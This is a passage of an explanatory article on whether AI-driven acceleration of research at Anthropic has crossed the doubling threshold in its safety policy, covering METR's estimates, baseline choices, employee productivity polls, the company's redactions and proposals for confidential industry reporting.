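METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, because compute growth had not sped up. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped people do research, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

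Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two could depend on the 80% estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. A total between 2 and 2.25 would therefore cross the threshold under a policy that counts any doubling, but not under one that counts only a doubling caused by AI.

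METR treated employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated half that gain.

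Even if the employees were right, the company would speed up much less. Suppose an engineer's own work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If she becomes 12 times as fast, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. She may also start doing extra tasks just because they have become easy, such as drawing ten charts instead of one. This substitution can make speed gains look too large, so METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced in a May survey of AI users.

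The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute rules out only one version of this explanation, because money also pays for researchers, data and computing time for smaller experiments. Steady growth in these inputs would already be part of the old trend, but if any of them began to grow faster in 2025, progress could speed up without any help from AI.

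The inputs are hard to separate even in principle. A company whose models are improving quickly attracts more investment, and it may spend that money on running more agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the company's list prices. This counts as both higher spending and use of AI, so an economist and an evaluator could attribute the same progress to different causes without either being wrong.

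Researchers' accounts of who came up with the important ideas are another kind of evidence. OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas together with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. These accounts suggest that AI has sped up research mainly by carrying out people's ideas. They depend on memory and on what each person considers central, so they can't be converted into a percentage.

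### Choosing the baseline

An acceleration is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent one. Suppose a developer gained 8 points a year until early 2024, then 12 points a year until October 2025, and now gains 20. The current rate is 1.7 times the rate in the second period and 2.5 times the rate in the first, so it exceeds a threshold of two only when compared with the first.

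METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more exceptional than it is. The industry's progress was also uneven over that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. OpenAI released the first widely known model of this kind in September 2024, so METR's baseline includes months before and after these models appeared.

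Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required a different comparison again. It used growth from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute instead of benchmark scores, for the world's most capable model from any developer. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers may therefore be more relevant to that policy than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. OpenAI's internal version of the index, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, also suggests a modest speed-up across the frontier. It shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and the two periods overlap.

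A policy also has to specify how long the faster pace must last. METR saw no evidence that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in the conclusion. One year of data contains only a few major models, and a single delayed release can change the slope considerably.

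### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. Her reading fits METR's central estimate. It is weaker if the policy counts only the acceleration that AI caused, or if it requires more certainty than an estimate with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 provides.

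Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

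Readers outside the company can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could share its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but Anthropic also cut METR's detailed description of the data it had seen. That data included headcount figures, which would help test the explanation based on spending.

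McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern about rivals is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most contested points. METR's staff disagreed about some of these points, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. If so, readers who relied on that report would have been misled about how close the acceleration was to a factor of two.

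In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies report some measures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. These measures include how much computing power goes to each kind of work and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. They also suggest that companies track headcount and how researchers spend their time. Such records would make it easier to tell whether AI or larger budgets sped up progress, if companies started keeping them before the acceleration began.
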